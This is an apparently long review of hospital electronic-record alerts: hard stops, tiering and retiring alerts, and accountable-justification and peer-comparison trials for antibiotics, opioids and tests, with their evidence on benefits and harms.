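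Blocking orders can work well for duplicate laboratory tests. Cleveland Clinic first tried a pop-up warning about tests already ordered that day, but doctors ignored it. The clinic then blocked these orders and displayed the latest result instead, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (2014). The list grew from a dozen tests to nearly 1,300, and doctors asked the clinic to remove only a handful. Doctors could still phone the laboratory to get a test repeated, but did so for only 3% of orders.

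*Duplicate laboratory test reduction using a clinical decision support tool* (Procop, Yerian and colleagues, 2014) found that the block stopped 11,790 duplicate orders in two years and saved $183,586, with no reports of harm. A later comparison, *Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015), found that the block was 92.3% effective and a warning that doctors could bypass was 42.6% effective. The warnings apparently ran in the clinic's regional hospitals, where half the practitioners were in private practice, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the doctors.

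Blocks can also reduce orders placed in the wrong patient's record. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. One group had to click to confirm the patient's identity before ordering, another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age to open the order screen, and the third had no check. Clicking lowered the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing lowered them by 40%.

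The researchers counted these errors by looking for orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. Of the 223 such events they checked, 170 were real wrong-patient orders. The measure leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to reach a patient, so it can show that near misses fell but not that injuries did.

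*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a similar 35% fall in near misses over eight weeks. It also reports that the hard stop in Adelman's trial added 6.6 seconds per ordering session. Columbia University's *Our Impact* reports a usual rate of 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. If each session produced one order, clinicians would spend about 183 hours typing per 100,000 orders to prevent 23 near misses, or roughly eight hours for each. The time per near miss would be lower if sessions usually contained several orders.

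### Fewer tests and fewer recorded infections

Many recent evaluations of hard stops concern tests for *Clostridioides difficile*. Some people carry this bacterium without being ill, and laxatives often cause diarrhoea in hospital, so a positive test can lead doctors to treat a carrier whose diarrhoea has another cause. Hospitals therefore block the test for patients who have recently taken a laxative or already been tested.

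ACP's *Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (2022) describes a study of 15 American hospitals.

| | Tests per 1,000 patient-days, before and after | Unadjusted fall | Adjusted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop (9 hospitals) | 13.1 → 9.9 | 24% | 33% |
| Soft stop (4 hospitals) | 10.5 → 7.6 | 28% | 23% |
| Human intervention outside the record (2 hospitals) | 12.6 → 9.9 | 21% | 21% |

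The hard stop's advantage appears only after adjustment, and the hospitals were not randomly assigned to their methods. The human intervention worked nearly as well as the soft stop without adding an alert.

American hospitals report every new positive *C. difficile* test as a case, so a hospital that tests less will record fewer infections even if just as many patients are ill. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues, 2023) reports that after five Michigan hospitals introduced a block, orders for the test fell by 28% and recorded hospital infections by 58%. *Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing declined overall at a New York hospital that tried both kinds of alert in turn, but only the hard stop was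 followed by a lower recorded infection rate.

Following patients who were refused a test gives better evidence of safety. At the University of North Carolina's medical centre, specialists turned down 20 requests for an exception. None of those patients later received antibiotics for C. difficile, and the only one who needed a test during the same stay tested negative (Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*). The Michigan researchers found no readmissions due to delayed testing. Both results are reassuring, but 20 patients are too few to rule out an occasional missed infection.

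### How a block can do harm

Delay is the most obvious harm. How serious it is depends on how quickly a clinician can reach someone with the authority to lift the block and how long the patient can wait. A hospital in Massachusetts linked its *C. difficile* block to a chat group staffed by infection specialists and ran it only from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, presumably because nobody could promise a quick answer at other times. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) report that the block fired 432 times in about a year. Testing went ahead 79 times, and 20 of those tests were positive. Their report appears under the title *Influenza Positivity in Acute Myocardial Infarction Compared With Other Emergency Department Diagnoses*, which belongs to a different study.

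Clinicians also find ways around the software's rules. In one study in the Powers review, a hard stop required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, and some avoided the template. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold for the block. Doctors facing a compulsory pain assessment clicked through it by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records. False data can do more damage than an override, because the next clinician will read it as fact and other alerts may depend on it.

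Doctors can get around some hard stops without entering false data. *Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing* reports that one medical centre limited how often a single order could repeat a test, but this did not stop doctors from placing several separate orders. Doctors can also bypass the software. At Cleveland's regional hospitals, many could still write an order on paper and hand it to a clerk, so the clinic used only soft stops there to avoid leaving a clerk or nurse caught between the doctor and the block. Doctors can also order by telephone, but the person taking the call can mishear the drug or dose.

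Clinicians may not use an approved route even when there is one. In North Carolina, 38% of the 85 orders that broke the testing guideline went ahead without the required approval from specialists. The share fell from 53% in the first month to 33% in the sixth, after a senior doctor began emailing clinicians to ask why. Three of the 18 clinicians emailed had not known about the rule.

The rule's author may also have overlooked a legitimate case. Michigan's infection specialists lifted the block 289 times, mostly for critically ill patients with sepsis and for patients with cirrhosis who could not stop taking laxatives. Twenty-six of the 248 tests that followed were positive, and an absolute block would have delayed or prevented treatment for those patients, though some may have been carriers. The Philadelphia researchers did foresee preventive use of the antibiotic, but the on-screen message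 mentioned only urgent need. A doctor who wanted to prevent an infection could easily have concluded that the exception did not apply.

A hard stop can block a correct order if the software misreads it. At a hospital in Jianyang, China, the software blocked prescriptions with an obvious error in the route, such as a cream to be swallowed. Route alerts of all grades fell from 1,745 in October 2022 to 20 in August 2023. Yue, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and impact of an evidence-based pre-audit prescription decision system*, suggest that many of the early alerts came from mismatches between the hospital's list of routes and the software's. The hospital had first run the software in shadow mode, but this apparently did not remove all the mismatches.

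### Two orders for the same antibiotic

A block is easiest to defend when the order is almost certainly an error, no patient could legitimately need it, and a clinician who disagrees can get a quick decision. The Philadelphia trial and the 2013 overdose at UCSF involved the same antibiotic, but these criteria favor blocking only the overdose, not the order in the trial.

The UCSF order was for 38½ tablets in a single dose, for a boy who normally took one. Even the high doses doctors use to treat *Pneumocystis* pneumonia are far smaller, so the order had no plausible clinical reason and was almost certainly a mistake. If the system had blocked it, the resident would have had to make a phone call. The boy was in hospital for a routine procedure and could have waited for his tablet.

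The limit would have to be well above the usual maximum, though. In the Boston study of doses at least 5% over the daily maximum, reviewers judged 1,259 of 1,418 overrides appropriate. A block at that level would have stopped about eight justified orders for every unjustified one, and most of the unjustified orders did not reach the patient. A limit at several times the highest dose in any accepted treatment would miss smaller errors but rarely stop a correct order.

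Ordering the antibiotic with warfarin is dangerous, but doctors often do it deliberately. Some patients need both drugs, and doctors can manage the risk by lowering the warfarin dose and testing clotting more often. Doctors could appeal the block by phoning the pharmacy, which should have been quick, yet four patients still missed or waited for treatment. Their doctors may not have called, or may not have realised that the patients qualified for an exception. For this order, having a pharmacist call the doctor is easier to defend than a block, because the patient's treatment does not depend on the doctor knowing how to appeal.

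## Tiering, retiring and suppressing alerts

Blocking an order outright is suitable for only a few orders, so hospitals that want to reduce alert fatigue mostly change which warnings clinicians see. They can sort alerts by severity, retire useless ones, or add conditions that suppress alerts where they do not apply. These changes have removed large numbers of alerts, but few researchers have checked whether patients were harmed as a result.

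### Sorting alerts by severity

Tiering means sorting alerts by severity so that only the most serious interrupt. Paterno and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two teaching hospitals that used the same graded list of interactions. At one, doctors had to give up one of the two drugs when they got the most severe alerts and had to give a reason to override the middle grade, while the mildest alerts did not interrupt them. The other hospital interrupted doctors with the same kind of alert for every grade.

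Doctors complied with all of the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital and 34% of them at the untiered one. Doctors at the tiered hospital could not override those alerts, so their full compliance does not measure attention. Moderately severe alerts offer a better comparison because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors complied with 29% of these alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the untiered one. The study compared only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways.

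Later evidence is mixed. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, includes a hospital that changed the tiers, appearance and conditions of its interaction alerts at the same time. The share of alerts that clinicians accepted then rose to about four times what it had been, even though the number of alerts rose from 1,087 to 2,630. Nobody can tell how much of this improvement came from tiering. Hussain and colleagues compared acceptance rates across 22 studies and saw no sign that clinicians accepted tiered pop-ups more often than other pop-ups.

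A hospital that uses tiers has to decide which drug interactions belong in each one, and expert panels have drawn up lists for the highest and lowest tiers. AHRQ PSNet summarises a list of 15 severe interactions that one panel agreed every electronic record should warn about. The panel included pharmacists, physicians and developers of electronic records and drug databases.

Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues published the opposite list in 2013, naming 33 interactions between drugs or drug classes that need not interrupt anyone. To compile it, researchers examined 4,077 drug pairs that had set off 158,794 alerts in six months, according to FierceHealthcare. The 33 interactions had produced 36% of the interaction alerts at one institution. Each hospital must still judge the many interactions that appear on neither list.

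### Reviewing a hospital's alerts step by step

In 2020 Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) in Nashville started Clickbusters, which it describes as a grassroots programme to improve its alerts (VUMC, 2022). *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) explains how the programme worked.

Staff began with an inventory. The hospital had 419 alerts in use, not counting its standard drug checks, and they fired 488,425 times a week. Only 42,982 of those firings were interruptive. Clinicians accepted 9.1% of the interruptive alerts and 1.5% of all alerts.

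The team then ranked groups of related alerts by burden, which it calculated as the number of firings plus ten times the number of interruptive overrides. Flu vaccination alerts, for example, fired 39,740 times and had 6,681 interruptive overrides, for a score of 106,550.

Ranking alerts saves work because a few of them usually cause most of the interruptions. In *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology*, Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues (2020) found that 25 of nearly 170 interruptive alerts at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio accounted for 90% of the volume.

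The next step is to review each alert. At Vanderbilt, volunteer clinicians looked at cases in which colleagues had overridden the alert, read their comments, and wrote to the people who received it most often. They also checked the clinical evidence and consulted specialists. In its instructions, the programme warns against relying on specialists alone. For example, a cancer specialist may know most about breast screening, but primary care doctors usually order it and receive the reminders.

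Reviewers at Nationwide found one alert that had fired several hundred times for a single patient. Only an entry by a nurse could stop it, but nothing in the alert indicated this to doctors. A handful of clinicians in one specialty received nearly half the firings of another alert, because it conflicted with how they normally worked.

Reviewers then leave the alert alone, change it or retire it. The Vanderbilt volunteers reviewed 84 alerts, left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and turned off 10. Staff make each change in a test copy of the record system and keep the old version in case they need to restore it. After release, they watch how often the alert fires, read new comments, and check the aspect of care the alert was meant to improve.

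The Vanderbilt volunteers competed for points and a "golden mouse" trophy. Some spent two hours and others more than 20, while the organisers spent about 120 hours on preparation. Many hospitals can't spare that much staff time. *A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden* describes a less labour-intensive attempt, in which one nurse informaticist and a small support team concentrated on the most frequent alerts to nurses.

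The table compares the two programmes with the changes to interaction alerts described above and with a hospital that stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity.

| Change | Alerts before | Alerts after | What else the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide Children's | 7,250 a week | 4,400 a week | Two documentation tasks |
| Vanderbilt | 488,425 a week | About 417,000 a week | No patient outcomes |
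| Several changes at once | 1,087 in eight months | 2,630 in eight months | Acceptance about four times as high |
| Intermediate alerts removed | 19,217 | 4,461 | Acceptance up from 2.1% to 3.9% |

One alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of the 71,227 weekly firings that Vanderbilt eliminated. A primary care doctor with no certified training in building alerts had chosen to review it. McCoy, Russo and colleagues call the eliminated firings "clicks", but the hospital had fewer interruptive firings than that, so at least 28,000 of the 71,227 were passive and had not required a click.

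Neither Vanderbilt nor Nationwide measured injuries, but Nationwide did track two tasks after changing the reminders for them. After it switched off a reminder to review patients' tobacco history, doctors reviewed it as often as before, so the reminder had apparently made no difference. After it redesigned and restricted a reminder to sign admission orders, the share of orders signed within 24 hours fell slightly. The hospital would probably have missed this drop if it had counted only alerts.

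### Narrowing an alert instead of removing it

An allergy alert is less useful if the patient has already taken the drug safely. Software could suppress the alert if the patient has received the same drug since staff recorded the allergy and nobody has recorded a new reaction, on the assumption that the patient tolerates the drug. At the Birmingham hospital that Masud and colleagues studied, this rule would have removed up to about 53,000 allergy alerts in a year, just over half of the total.

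Masud and colleagues' upper estimate of 70% also includes patients who received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and that earlier dose may have caused the reaction. A later dose does not prove tolerance either, because the researchers did not check whether patients reacted to it. A cautious rule could keep every alert about a potentially life-threatening reaction. This would keep relatively few alerts, since such reactions made up only 13% of overridden alerts with a known reaction. Nobody has yet tested the proposal on patients.

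Drug interaction rules can also use more facts about the patient. At a large teaching hospital, one combination of blood thinners accounted for half of 38,409 alerts classed as very severe, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. The software looked for interacting drugs over too long a period, so a patient who switched from injections to tablets, for example, could set off a false alert without ever receiving both at once. The rules also did not use heart tracings, so they warned about drugs that prolong the QT interval even when the patient's interval was normal.

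Displaying such facts inside an alert works less well than using them to decide whether it should appear. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* includes a randomised trial of interaction alerts that showed the patient's potassium level. Doctors were less likely to accept the alerts when that level was dangerously high. (Some hospitals leave the decision to machine-learning filters, which estimate whether an alert is worth showing.)

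Silencing repeat alerts is simpler. In the Boston intensive care units with the new commercial system, showing each warning about a patient only once would have removed 70% of the overridden interaction alerts. But a different doctor may be in charge the next time, or the patient's kidneys may have worsened, so a silenced alert needs to return under certain conditions, such as a higher dose or an abnormal test result. Nationwide silenced its admission-order reminder for only an hour after each appearance.

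Other alerts go to someone who cannot act on them. Radiologists and pathologists at Nationwide received some alerts only because the record system listed them as physicians. A clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital, interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), complained about having to order antiseptic wipes for patients with a central line, which nurses could do themselves.

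Hussain and colleagues found that sending alerts to staff in a more suitable role was the only design that appeared to raise acceptance. On average, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice in pop-ups and 62% of the advice that reached them in other ways, usually through a pharmacist. This comparison favours pharmacists because they pass on only the warnings they consider relevant. Prescribers may also find advice from a colleague more polite and easier to accept than a pop-up in red capitals.

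Pharmacists then have to sort through the overrides. At the hospital with the blood-thinner alerts, they made a recommendation after only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. The pharmacists therefore reviewed about 39 overrides for each accepted recommendation.

A hospital can also make an alert passive. Vanderbilt replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with an indicator beside the reading in the patient's chart. A passive alert suits information doctors can use whenever they look at the reading, but not a warning about a dangerous order. Alerts can also appear at the wrong time. One junior doctor told Newton and colleagues that a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status appeared when the doctor had opened the chart for another reason.

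### Dangers that no longer produce an alert

The main objection to removing alerts is that it reduces a nuisance but makes mistakes harder to detect. The log shows when a clinician overrides a correct alert, so someone investigating an injury can find the override, but the same mistake leaves no trace if the hospital has removed the alert. Ray and colleagues warn that making alerts more specific could create dangerous false negatives. Chaparro and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor might lack information that a removed alert would have provided.

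Supporters reply that clinicians already miss many correct alerts and would notice more if there were fewer false ones. The signal detection model used earlier to explain distrust shows when this would work. Suppose a hospital displays 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are correct, and clinicians act on 38% of the correct ones, or about 8. If the hospital removes 800 alerts, including 4 correct ones, 16 of the remaining 200 are correct, and the same clinicians should act on about 74% of those, or 12.

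Patients would be better off in this example, even though the hospital removed four correct alerts. But if the hospital chose badly, and nine of the 20 correct alerts were among the 800 it removed, clinicians would act on only about seven and patients would be worse off.

The model assumes that clinicians notice when alerts improve and pay more attention to them. The hospital that removed intermediate alerts provides little evidence of this. Its alerts fell by 77%, but the share that clinicians accepted rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%. If the two periods were equally long, the number of accepted alerts fell from about 400 to about 170. Some of the lost acceptances may not have mattered to patients. The higher acceptance rate does not prove that clinicians paid more attention, because it would have risen anyway if the hospital had removed the alerts they were least likely to accept.

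The randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units is more encouraging. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a panel of intensive care doctors and pharmacists judged only 62% of the potential interaction alerts clinically relevant. Patients received fewer high-risk drug combinations with the more selective software, which suggests that clinicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts. But the trial's main outcome did not include injuries from interactions that no longer triggered an alert.

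A hospital can look for those injuries by keeping a retired alert in shadow mode and having staff read a sample of the charts it flags. Brigham and Women's already runs new alerts this way for up to a month before release. The hospital could also enter simulated dangerous prescriptions to see whether the system still warns about them.

### Why experts disagree about what to drop

Experts who agree on how often two drugs cause an injury can still disagree about whether to warn. In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* (Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues, 2013), a panel agreed that severity should depend on the balance of risk and benefit for the patient. Companies that sell drug databases don't have the patient's details, so they grade each pair of drugs for a generic case. One panel member argued that an interaction should count as more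 severe if doctors can easily prescribe something else, because there is less reason to accept the risk. Phansalkar and colleagues also found no agreement on how many severity grades there should be. The US veterans' health system uses two, "critical" and "significant", while one proposal has five.

The right severity level also depends on the setting. A pair of drugs that disturbs heart rhythm is less worrying for a patient in intensive care, where staff monitor the heart continuously, than for one about to go home. Local panels therefore often overrule the supplier's ratings. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical center whose panel lowered the severity of 99 of its 201 most frequent interaction alerts.

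Experts also differ about what an alert is for. A cardiologist doesn't need a warning about a common heart drug if alerts are only meant to inform, but may need it as much as anyone if they are also meant to catch slips. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* reports that van der Sijs and colleagues suggested tailoring alerts to professional experience, but warned that experts also make errors when distracted or forgetful.

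### Why hospitals add alerts more easily than they remove them

New alerts are cheap to create. Khan and Schnipper cite a study in which 94 new drug alerts cost between $252 and $518 each, plus 10% to 20% of that each year for maintenance. This apparently leaves out the time of the clinicians who have to answer the alerts. A new alert is also easier to introduce than a change in how people work. One clinical leader at Brigham and Women's said people always choose the computer solution when they have the option.

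Fear of blame also favours adding alerts. After a patient is injured, a hospital can add an alert to show that it responded. Staff who decide on alerts told Khan and Schnipper that colleagues worried about citations from the hospital's accreditor and did not trust clinicians to remember the right step. One described the prevailing view as "over alerting is better than under alerting". Retiring an alert carries legal risk and earns little credit for the interruptions it prevents. Hussain and colleagues add that pressure from patient-safety groups can make it hard to justify disabling alerts.

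Removal also takes more work. At Brigham and Women's, a proposed change may wait a month for one committee, which then refers it to another. An information systems leader said that comparing existing alerts with a new policy on contrast dye had taken months, and admitted that staff had fallen behind on reviewing alerts after release. The people who asked for an alert often did not help design it, so the staff who built it had to guess what problem it was meant to solve. Khan and Schnipper interviewed only seven people involved in managing alerts, all in one health system. However, the Mayo Clinic faces a similar obstacle, because it cannot drop the regulatory requirements behind some of its most overridden alerts.

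Some hospitals have tried to make the two decisions more equal. At Nationwide, anyone who wants a new interruptive alert must fill in a form with a description of the current workflow, data showing the need, and a plan for monitoring the effect. A physician and two analysts then decide whether an interruptive alert is the right tool. Vanderbilt reviews every alert once or twice a year, so keeping an old alert also requires a decision.

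## Written justification and comparison with peers

Improving a warning does little if doctors already know the advice and ignore it. Most doctors know, for example, that antibiotics do not cure a cold. Researchers have therefore tried social pressure instead of information, by asking doctors to justify their decisions in writing and by comparing them with their peers. Both methods reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions in a large randomised trial, but results for other treatments are mixed, and much of the effect can fade once the pressure stops.

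### How the two devices work

Accountable justification is a prompt for a written reason that appears when a prescriber orders something guidelines advise against. Colleagues can see the reason in the patient's record. If the prescriber leaves the box empty, the software enters "No justification given". The prescriber can still go ahead with the order, so the prompt is a soft stop. Unlike the private reason codes that many systems collect, it puts the prescriber's reputation at stake. Some prescribers may also cancel the order to avoid the extra typing.

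In peer comparison, prescribers receive regular messages, usually monthly emails, comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. The method relies on prescribers' wish to do as well as their colleagues. The emails do not interrupt anyone's work, but they describe a rate over many patients, so they cannot stop a particular bad order. Clinics in Kenya have used a similar ranking for AI alerts that staff ignore.

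Ordinary alerts are meant to tell doctors something they may not know. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections*, the protocol for the antibiotic trial, argues that information has limited value if doctors already know the guideline.

### The antibiotic trial

Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested written justification, peer comparison, and a third device called suggested alternatives. When a doctor tried to prescribe an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, suggested alternatives offered other treatments to order instead. It makes the better choice easier and does not depend on what colleagues think.

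The trial included 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned each practice none, one, two or all three of the devices, and clinicians in every group received education about the guidelines. For 18 months, they tracked antibiotic prescriptions at adults' visits for flu, acute bronchitis and colds, which antibiotics do not help.

| Group | Visits with an antibiotic, at the start | At month 18 | Extra fall compared with control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
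|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |

Prescribing in the control practices fell by 11 points, which is more than half the fall in any other group. The education may have helped, and clinicians may have prescribed fewer antibiotics because they knew researchers were watching. In a smaller pilot of the same three devices, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016), the prescribing rate for such infections also fell, from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the researchers could not link the fall to any of the devices.

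The extra fall with suggested alternatives was almost as large as with peer comparison, but it was not statistically significant, so the trial leaves open whether suggested alternatives work.

*Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine, 2017) reports that the two successful interventions, accountable justification and peer comparison, prevented one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients. That fits the published figures only if a practice uses both and their effects add up to about 12 percentage points. On its own, accountable justification prevented about one prescription for every 14 patients, and peer comparison about one for every 19.

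As a safety check, the researchers counted patients who had left without an antibiotic and returned within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. About 0.4% did so in the control practices and 1.4% in the practices with both accountable justification and peer comparison, the only group with a significantly higher rate than control. One extra return visit per 100 untreated patients may be acceptable, but doctors under both kinds of pressure may have withheld some antibiotics that patients needed.

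### After the interventions ended

Linder and colleagues (2017) compared prescribing at the end of the trial with prescribing 12 months later. The table uses the rates in Healio's *Durable change in antibiotic prescribing requires long-term interventions* (2017). (The rates for the end of the trial are slightly higher than those in the original paper.)

| Group | End of trial | 12 months later | Gap to control, end of trial | Gap to control, 12 months later |
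|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | | |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |

Accountable justification lost about four-fifths of its advantage over the control group, and peer comparison lost about two-fifths, partly because the control practices kept improving. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, the researchers suggest that peer comparison lasted longer because it did not rely on prompts in the record, and that careful prescribing may have become part of how doctors saw themselves. Accountable justification works at the moment of ordering, which may explain why doctors went back to their old habits when the prompt disappeared. Linder thought clinics might keep the interventions permanently because they cost little,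 according to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work if adopted long term*.

The effect of peer comparison also faded in a larger study without a control group, *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses Following the Conclusion of an Education and Feedback Intervention in Primary Care*. The study covered 260,900 visits to 29 practices, where doctors had received education and comparisons with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an antibiotic fell from 35.2% to 23.0% during the programme, then rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, reversing about half of the improvement.

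### Unneeded tests in older patients

In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) applied accountable justification to laboratory tests. Their trial, BEAGLE, randomly assigned 60 primary care practices in the Chicago area to education alone or education plus alerts. The alerts stressed possible harms and described what guidelines or most colleagues recommended.

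One alert was about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer that often leads to needless treatment in men over 75. It warned doctors that if they gave no justification, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record", according to Medical Xpress (2024). A similar alert covered urine tests in older women. A third alert, about older patients whose diabetes drugs had lowered their blood sugar too much, did not ask for a justification.

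| Target | Practices with alerts, before and after | Education only, before and after | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests per 100 men aged 76 or over | 32.0 → 28.5 | 28.2 → 32.4 | −8.7 |
| Urine tests with no specific reason recorded, per 100 women tested | 33.7 → 24.2 | 27.3 → 24.9 | −5.5 |
| Overtreated diabetes per 100 patients aged 75 or over | 20.0 → 16.7 | 15.9 → 15.9 | −1.4 |

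In the statistical model, PSA testing hardly changed in the practices with alerts and rose by 8.2 per 100 in the others, so the alerts seem to have held testing steady.

The effect was smallest for diabetes, the only target without a written justification. But stopping a drug a patient already takes is also harder than not ordering a test, so the difference does not prove that the justification mattered. The trial also does not show whether the social content of the alerts worked better than a plain alert would have. Persell and colleagues cite a trial that found no significant benefit from plain alerts about similar guidelines, but also a non-randomised study in which a simple recommendation reduced PSA testing.

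The researchers found no increase in emergency care for urinary infections. But among patients whose diabetes had been tightly controlled, the share whose blood sugar later rose well above target increased from 1.0% to 2.8% in the practices with alerts and fell from 2.5% to 1.6% in the others. Only 22 patients in the practices with alerts and 11 in the others were affected at the end of the trial, so the size of this harm is uncertain.

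According to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), PSA testing rose again in the year after the alerts stopped and the small benefit for diabetes disappeared, but the rate of unexplained urine tests stayed lower.

### Opioids and risky drugs

*Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) tested written justification and peer comparison for opioid prescribing. The trial covered 22,616 patients at 48 practices who had new back, joint or other pain and had not taken an opioid in the past year. Doctors at every practice saw an alert with a guideline when they ordered an opioid. Some also had to write a justification, some received monthly emails comparing them with other doctors, and some got both.

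The written justification had no statistically significant effect on opioid prescribing. The adjusted odds of a prescription were 26% lower with it, but the confidence interval ran from 54% lower to 18% higher. Doctors prescribed opioids to 3.1% of patients, compared with the 20% the researchers had planned for, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The hospitals' software committees had also asked the researchers not to add a note when a doctor left the justification blank, which removed some of the pressure on doctors.

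The odds were 40% lower in the practices assigned to peer comparison, but the difference was just as large in the months before the first email. Kraemer and colleagues nevertheless credit the emails. The researchers suggest that doctors changed their prescribing because they expected to be compared. Those practices may also have prescribed fewer opioids from the start, which the researchers could not check because they lacked accurate data from before the trial.

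Peer comparison has better support in surgery. Wagner, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2024), in *Peer comparison or guideline-based feedback and postsurgery opioid prescriptions*, tested two kinds of email, one about what other surgeons prescribed and one about what the guideline recommended. According to RAND's *Nudging prescribers to reduce excess opioids after surgery*, the emails went to surgeons who had been prescribing too much. Martinez (2025), who studied how 19 Californian hospitals put the emails into practice, calls them successful.

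In *Peer and Patient Feedback to Increase Adherence to Postoperative Opioid Prescribing Guidelines* (2025), Agarwal, Ebert and colleagues sent 143 surgical clinicians monthly reports that compared them with their peers and included patients' own accounts of their pain. Adherence to the guidelines rose, and patients' pain control did not worsen. Because the reports combined both kinds of feedback, the trial cannot show how much the comparison with peers contributed. Including patients' pain scores does address the objection that a ranking based only on the number of pills prescribed would reward surgeons who left patients in pain.

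Trials of other nudges for older patients' drugs have had conflicting results. In *Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults* (2026), a trial with 201 primary care physicians, prompts in the record led doctors to stop potentially inappropriate drugs more often. One version used precommitment, in which a doctor agrees to a step in advance. Chart reviews found that 1.4% of patients died in the precommitment group, 3.9% in the group with the other version, and 1.8% under usual care. The 3.9% figure may be due to chance, but the trial's adverse event reporting system was a poor safety check because it had recorded no serious events.

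*Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) examines a trial that found no benefit from six tools meant to prevent overtreatment of diabetes in older adults. One tool, similar to the "suggested alternatives" intervention, put metformin, a safer drug, at the top of the list. In a pilot at two clinics, the tools had improved adherence to the guideline by about five percentage points.

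A 786-participant trial could test accountable justification for risky drugs more directly. It includes separate prompts for justification and commitment when older patients take high-risk drug combinations, and was due to finish collecting its main data in May 2026, according to BiotechHunter's *Reducing High-Risk Geriatric Polypharmacy Via EHR Nudges R01 Trial*.

### Errors and judgement calls

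Accountable justification works best when a doctor can't write a convincing reason for a wrong order, such as an antibiotic for a cold. But a doctor who prescribes an opioid can usually cite severe pain. In Kraemer's trial, doctors went ahead with 394 of the 447 orders that triggered the guideline alert, and only 13 opened the attached list of non-opioid treatments. The researchers suspect that most had already considered the alternatives.

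Most medication alerts are closer to the opioid case. When nine out of ten alerts do not fit the patient, requiring doctors to justify overrides would mostly make them defend correct decisions in public. Some would change a good order to avoid having to justify it.

Ranking doctors by how often they override alerts could single out doctors whose judgement is hardly worse than their colleagues', as it would have in the Boston study of kidney-related alerts. A hospital could rank doctors by inappropriate overrides instead, but someone would have to read the charts to identify them. Surgeons are easier to compare because their guidelines give a recommended amount for each procedure.

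### Changing the diagnosis instead of the treatment

A prompt that depends on the recorded diagnosis is easy to avoid. A doctor who wants to give an antibiotic for bronchitis can record sinusitis, for which an antibiotic is sometimes appropriate. The prompt then doesn't appear and the doctor's ranking improves, but the patient still gets the antibiotic and now has a false diagnosis in their record.

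In the BEAGLE trial, a urine test counted as unnecessary if the doctor had recorded no specific reason for it, so a doctor could improve the score by adding a diagnosis code and ordering the same test. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that the result proves that documentation improved, but not necessarily that testing fell. Among all the older women, including those who had no test, urinalyses fell by only 1 per 100 compared with the control group. If doctors had mainly learned to record a reason, that might also explain why the improvement lasted after the alerts stopped.

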